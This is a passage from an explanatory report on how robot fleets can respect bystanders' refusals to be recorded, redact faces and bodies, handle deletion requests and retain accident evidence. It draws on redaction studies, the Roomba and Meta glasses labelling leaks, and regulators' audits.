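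5. **Immediately afterwards.** The software blanks out her whole figure in the video it is holding, back to the moment it first detected her, and keeps doing so while she is in view. The robot still uses its live sensors to avoid her and the dog.
6. **At about 5 seconds.** She walks past. One second after the cameras lose sight of her, the software discards the number 17, and the robot writes a log entry and drives on.

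| Log field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 8:00–8:30 |
| Place | Street and block |
| Signal | Raised palm |
| Result | Accepted, one person blanked out |
| Time from raised hand to confirmation | 0.7 seconds |
| Software version | The version running that day |

The entry contains no picture or description of the person who refused. It gives a half-hour period because the exact time, combined with video from a shop's camera, could identify her.

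The timings come from BLINDSPOT, which detects a swipe rather than a raised palm, so an operator would need to test them on its own robots. The operator should also treat unclear gestures as refusals. If the system mistakenly blanks out a man waving to a friend, the company loses a few seconds of video, but if it misses a refusal, it records someone who said no.

The log can't show the refusals that the software missed. To measure how often that happens, the operator or the city could send testers to raise their hands at robots. If 100 raised hands produced only 90 log entries, the software would be missing one refusal in ten. The operator also needs a rule for accidents. If the robot hit the woman after she refused, the operator should save any video the robot still held and let her decide whether to use it.

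When someone raises her hand to refuse recording, her refusal ends when she walks away. If another robot comes round the corner ten minutes later, she has to raise her hand again, because the fleet would have to recognise her to apply her earlier refusal. Video that a robot has already saved is a separate problem, which depends on whether the operator can find and delete it.

### When the same people come back every day

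A machine operator whom a robot cart passes 48 times a shift can't raise his hand to refuse recording every time. Even if he did, a system that missed 10% of his gestures would still record him about five times, so he needs a refusal that stays in effect from one pass to the next.

The factory can offer an opt-out without a face register because it knows who works there. It is also easier to tell staff about recording, since they can learn what the cart's lights mean during training and see them every day. The employer could issue work vests with a marker that tells the cart to blank out the wearer. The markers should be identical, because if each had its own number, the cart's log would show where each worker had been all day.

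But if only a few people wear the marker, the shift leader can see who objected, and a worker who fears for his job may leave it off. Blurring faces also protects him less than it protects a pedestrian, because the roster shows who stands at each machine. The employer can avoid both problems by having the cart blank out everyone, including visitors, by default and asking for volunteers when engineers need clear video.

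## What must happen to the recordings afterwards?

When the woman with the dog raises her hand, the robot can blank her out of the video it has stored. After that, she depends on how the company handles its files. Her refusal does little to protect her if an unblurred copy has already reached a server, or if a contractor abroad has opened it to label its contents. People who never noticed the robot depend on the company even more.

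### A path that respects a refusal

An operator could handle its video in six steps:

1. The robot steers from live images and overwrites them within seconds. It saves a clip only for a purpose on a fixed list.
2. Before a clip leaves the robot, software blurs every face and number plate and blanks out anyone who refused.
3. The robot labels the clip with its purpose and a deletion date. The storage system checks the label whenever someone tries to open the clip, so an engineer collecting training video cannot open one saved for repairs.
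4. The system deletes the clip on its date, and any contractor with a copy must do the same.
5. The system logs who opened each clip, when and why. Someone from another team reads the log regularly.
6. Before anyone reuses a clip for a new purpose, a person outside that project checks whether a more heavily redacted version would do and who else would see it. The operator then lists the clip's number among those that trained a particular model.

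The periods below are suggestions for a delivery fleet.

| Purpose | What the operator keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Live images in the robot's memory | Seconds |
| Possible accidents | Encrypted video that staff cannot open alone | One week, or until a claim ends |
| Repairs | Sensor readings and blurred clips around a fault | Two weeks |
| Training | Blurred clips without exact time or place | One year, then a review |

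Faces are blurred before upload in all but the encrypted video, where an accident investigator may need to see them. The encrypted video still leaves out people who refused. The operator will need the times and places of training clips to answer deletion requests, so it should keep them in a separate index that only a few staff can open.

### How well does redaction work?

Software has to find a face before blurring it. A detector scans each frame, draws boxes around anything that might be a face, and scores each box. The software then blurs every box that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faces but also blurs more things that are not faces.

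*RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of 10,000 hours of video for training robots. Workers in 11 countries filmed it with six cameras in a hat, which also captured customers, colleagues and passers-by. A standard detector found only 25% of the faces in the team's test, partly because such detectors learn from photographs taken at eye level. The team's own detector found 77% of all faces, but only 51% of the smallest. A lower detection threshold would have raised the overall figure to 88%, but with four times as many mistaken blurs, often over the hands that robots are supposed to learn from. The team kept the higher threshold, giving up some bystanders' privacy to keep the video useful.

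Results on street video are better. Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026), in *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, protected 97.8% of faces in a public set of driving images, counting a face as protected only if the blur covered at least 80% of it. Most of the missed faces were ones the software estimated to be less than eight pixels wide, which it is designed to skip. Face recognition software that had the original pictures for comparison could still match about half of lightly blurred faces, but only 3% to 4% of faces blurred with the team's stronger method.

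An operator cannot assume such a figure will hold for its own robots. One free tool, deface, protected 96.6% of faces in the team's own recordings but 15.9% in the public set, where it found most of the heads but covered too little of them. The best method takes about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, so four seconds of video from one camera, at 30 frames a second, would take six minutes. A moving robot would need a faster and probably less accurate detector, or would have to keep its clips encrypted until it returned to the depot.

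### One clear frame is enough

Small error rates add up over a video. Suppose a detector misses a face in 2% of frames and a person appears in 100 frames, which is a little over three seconds. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector finds her face in every frame is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so there is an 87% chance that at least one frame shows her face clearly. With a miss rate of 0.1%, that chance is still about 10%.

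Misses are rarely independent, because whatever hides a face from the detector, such as dim light or a hood, usually lasts for many frames. If misses came in runs of 20 frames, the 100 frames would give only five separate chances of a miss, and the probability of a clear view would fall to about 10%. But each person the software missed would be visible for at least 20 frames, and the average would still be two clear frames per person.

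Tracking faces across frames fixes the scattered misses. If the software finds a face in frames 40 and 42, it can blur the same spot in frame 41. If it fills gaps of up to ten frames, a face in the middle of the clip stays unblurred only when the detector misses it at least 11 times in a row, which almost never happens by chance at a 2% miss rate. Hughes and colleagues track faces forwards and backwards in time, so the share of faces blurred in their released video should be higher than the single-frame figure of 77%.

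Tracking cannot help a person whom the detector never finds, so an operator should report the share of people who appear clearly in at least one frame after tracking. A fleet could miss very few faces overall and still expose the same night-shift nurse every time it passed her in the dark.

### Recognising someone without a face

People and software can also recognise someone by her clothes, build or walk. In *Generative Video Anonymization*, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026) altered the people in 50 short clips in different ways and tested how often recognition software could match a person in an original clip to the correct altered clip. A random guess would succeed about 2% of the time.

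| What the team did to the person | Matched by appearance | Matched by gait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 83.0% |
| Replaced the face | 97.5% | 76.6% |
| Blurred the whole body | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Replaced the whole body with a generated one | 24.5% | 42.6% |
| Covered the whole body in grey | 6.1% | 21.3% |

Replacing people's faces made no real difference to how well the software matched them by appearance, and even blurring the whole body helped surprisingly little. The test made recognition easy, though, because it compared people a few seconds apart, in the same clothes and the same place. On video that the team filmed in a Vienna museum, the software matched only 29% of visitors in unaltered footage, and replacing their faces did not lower that figure.

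Gait is the hardest cue to remove, because a video that preserves how someone moves also preserves how she walks. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which replaces whole bodies, cut gait matching from about 25% to 13% on one test. Someone would need an earlier recording of the woman's walk, but a fleet that passes her every morning might have one. The risk may also be higher than these tests show, because according to *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a privacy system for smart glasses, tests with fixed recognition software can greatly understate it when an attacker could train the software on redacted video.

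Location can identify a person even if the software greys out her whole body, because a grey shape may still leave the same front door every morning. The training copies should therefore carry no exact time or place, and an operator should avoid keeping long stretches of video from one residential street.

### What does redaction cost developers?

How much anonymising recordings reduces their value for training depends on what the robot is supposed to learn. For detecting pedestrians, the loss may be close to nothing. *R-LiViT* (2025) trained three detectors separately on original and anonymised roadside images, then tested every version on unaltered images. One detector scored 37.65 for finding people after training on the originals and 37.55 after training on the anonymised images, and the other two showed no significant difference either.

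Redacting whole bodies harms performance much more than redacting faces. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which every method of full-body redaction severely reduced performance, while face redaction did little harm where faces were small in the image. *ReGenHuman* (2026) reports that software becomes much worse at recognising actions once faces, skin and clothing are hidden. When Chen and colleagues covered people in grey, a standard detector detected only 8% of them. An operator that blanks out people who refused should have the training software ignore those areas, or the robot might learn that a person-shaped patch is empty sidewalk.

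Blurring faces makes it harder to teach a robot where people are looking. Buettner and colleagues measured how well software could locate the eyes, nose and ears in redacted images, with 100 equal to its results on the unaltered images. Blurring reduced the score to 22. Replacing the blurred heads with synthetic faces pointing the same way raised it to 70, though recognition software then matched 6.2% of faces, up from 4.0% with blurring. The improvement seems worth the higher match rate for a robot that needs to know whether a pedestrian has seen it. It also weakens the case for training on unaltered video, which South Korea will permit from 2027 where altered data would be inadequate.

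### How the Roomba images leaked

In 2020, contract workers in Venezuela labelled pictures that test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had taken inside people's homes. The workers posted at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups where they talked about their jobs. One showed a woman sitting on the toilet, and another showed a child. MIT Technology Review revealed the leak in December 2022.

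The maker, iRobot, replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the agreements testers then shared allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning but did not mention that people would look at them. Some testers had received gift cards worth as little as $30. The agreements also encouraged testers to keep children out of the robot's way, which made one adult responsible for everyone in the home.

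The failure in this case came at labelling, one of the five stages a recording can pass through. The robots had worked as designed, and at least one carried a sticker with a recording notice. But iRobot sent clear pictures to a labelling company, Scale AI, whose workers could copy them. An access log might have shown who had opened the pictures, but it could not have stopped anyone from photographing a screen. Redaction would have protected the woman even after the leak, and workers don't need to see her to mark furniture and cables.

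iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people in the 15 pictures. It did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would tell its other testers.

Much the same has since happened with Meta's camera glasses. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, a Kenyan labelling company, had seen people undressing and using the toilet in footage from the glasses. Former Meta employees said that software blurred faces before the workers saw them. One former employee admitted that the blurring sometimes failed in difficult light, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*. Meta also ended its contract with Sama, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice, as The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people* reports. Ending a contract punishes the workers, including any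 who reported the problem, without changing what the next contractor's workers will see.

Bystanders are now asking courts to hold companies responsible. In August 2026, lawyers suing Meta in California added plaintiffs who had never owned the company's glasses but had appeared in recordings made with them, according to *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026). Meta disputes the claims, and no court has ruled on them.

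Software now does some of the labelling. For RoboCap-10k, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions of what workers were doing. People still divided the recordings into episodes, reviewed 1,000 hours of descriptions, and marked faces to train the blurring software. People will probably still have to watch some of the video, so a company should choose those viewers carefully, pay them properly and tell the people in the video about them.

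### A deletion request with only a time and a place

Suppose the woman did not raise her hand, but on Thursday she writes to tell the operator that she walked her dog past a certain pharmacy at about 8:10 on Tuesday. The operator can delete whatever its robots filmed there around that time without searching for her face.

Robots record their own positions to steer, so the operator can search its index for any robot that came within 50 metres of the pharmacy between 8:00 and 8:20. Suppose it finds two, and each had that stretch of sidewalk in view for 40 seconds. The operator would use the clip numbers to find every copy, including backups, the labelling company's files and any training set. It would then delete those 40 seconds from the video recorded by every camera on each robot, and ask the labelling company to confirm in writing that it had deleted its copies.

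When someone asks the operator to delete recordings of her, it should not ask for proof that she was there, since an identity document would reveal more about her than the video does. Nobody has to watch the clips to delete them. If she can only say "one morning last week", the operator can delete the same 20 minutes from each day. It should then tell her how many clips it deleted, who else had copies, and whether a model had trained on them.

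A man who kicked a robot outside a pharmacy could ask the operator to delete the recording. So before deleting anything, the operator should check for reports of accidents or crimes and keep only the clips they concern. It could also limit each request to one street and a short period, so that nobody could have the whole archive deleted.

Few companies seem ready to handle deletion requests. Eleshin and colleagues examined the privacy policies of 20 American robotics companies and found that 80% did not mention that users could ask for deletion. Privacy policies offer bystanders even less. Help Net Security's *Connected homes* reports that when researchers in Budapest studied 20 makers of home cameras and doorbells, only a handful mentioned bystanders in their policies.

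### Once a model has trained on the video

Deleting a clip does not change a model already trained on it. The right next step depends on the model. One that only outputs "person, three metres ahead" cannot show anyone what the woman looked like, and one clip among millions will have had little effect on it. In that case, the operator can remove the clip from the training set before the next training run. If it retrains regularly, her video will stop influencing the model within months.

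Models that generate video, which robot makers use to predict how a scene will develop, could be more of a problem because they sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. If one could reproduce her face or her front door, the operator should stop using that model until it is retrained without the clip. Retraining from scratch is the only certain remedy, and it can be very expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, called machine unlearning, that adjust a model to remove the influence of particular examples, but it is difficult to verify that nothing remains.

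Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models as well as recordings. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the models it had developed using its customers' pictures. Such an order makes sense when a company had no right to most of its data, but deleting a navigation model over one clip would be excessive and could make a sidewalk robot less reliable.

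She also needs to know whether the company used her video. Theresia Crone, an activist quoted in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026), says this is very hard to prove. A list of the clips used to train each model would let the operator answer, though she would still have to trust the list. EU law may also help her less than the European Commission had planned. The Commission proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training, but the member states' text leaves people with the ordinary right to object, which a company can sometimes override. Campaigners have asked an Amsterdam court to stop Meta from training AI on glasses recordings of people in the Netherlands, and they expect a ruling by 24 December.

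### Deletion or evidence?

Deleting all the recordings immediately would protect the woman with the dog, but it could leave a man who tripped over the robot with no evidence. The company would still have its sensor logs and could choose which of them to show.

A robot can automatically save the right video after a crash or a hard stop, much as the "black box" proposals suggest. It may not notice when someone trips over it while it is parked, or when a wheelchair user goes into the road to get around it. Those people need the operator to keep ordinary video for a while. Illinois gives an injured person two years to sue, but keeping everyone's video for that long would be indefensible. A week seems a fair compromise if the robot displays a phone number and the operator keeps the video after one call from the injured person or anyone acting for them.

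During that week, staff should not be able to browse the video. *MIRAGE* describes a system that hides bystanders in the recording and gives the recovery keys to a trusted third party, which never receives the raw video. After authorisation, the third party releases a key for one person and one period of time. An operator could use a similar system to let an injured man's lawyer see the robot hit him while the people behind him stayed hidden.

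Keys also create a risk, because the police could demand them. Deleting the video best protects someone who fears being traced, which is the best reason not to extend the retention period from a week to a month. If that person asks for deletion while an injured man needs the same clip, the operator should keep the clip but leave them redacted, unless they are a witness and agree to help.

### Who could check?

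Someone outside the company has to test its claims, and examining a robot is not enough. In September 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority published a report on Meta's glasses, after its staff had taken a pair apart and monitored the app's traffic. *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they found empty database tables for grouping faces. But they could not read the memory chip, and encryption hid most of the traffic. An inspector who took apart a delivery robot would probably meet the same obstacles, and would learn nothing about the copies on the company's servers.

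European data protection authorities can also demand access to a company's premises and systems, which makes them the best auditors of storage and deletion in Europe. Britain's regulator, the ICO, has tried a gentler approach to Muse, Meta's AI agent. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that Meta has agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting. A fleet operator could offer the same, but such a scheme depends on what the company chooses to report.

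The obvious tool for an American city is the operating permit, which could require an independent laboratory to inspect the company's servers. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. In Germany, a works council could ask an expert to inspect the servers used by robot carts at work.

The laboratory could send testers to walk past the robots at known times, in daylight and in the dark, with some raising a hand to refuse. It would then look for them in the stored video, request deletion of some of the encounters, and search the backups and the labelling company's files for anything left. If 300 encounters produced no clear face, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the fleet stored clear faces of fewer than 1% of people like the testers. Showing that the figure was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters. The operator should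 pay for the tests, but the city should choose the laboratory and publish the failures.
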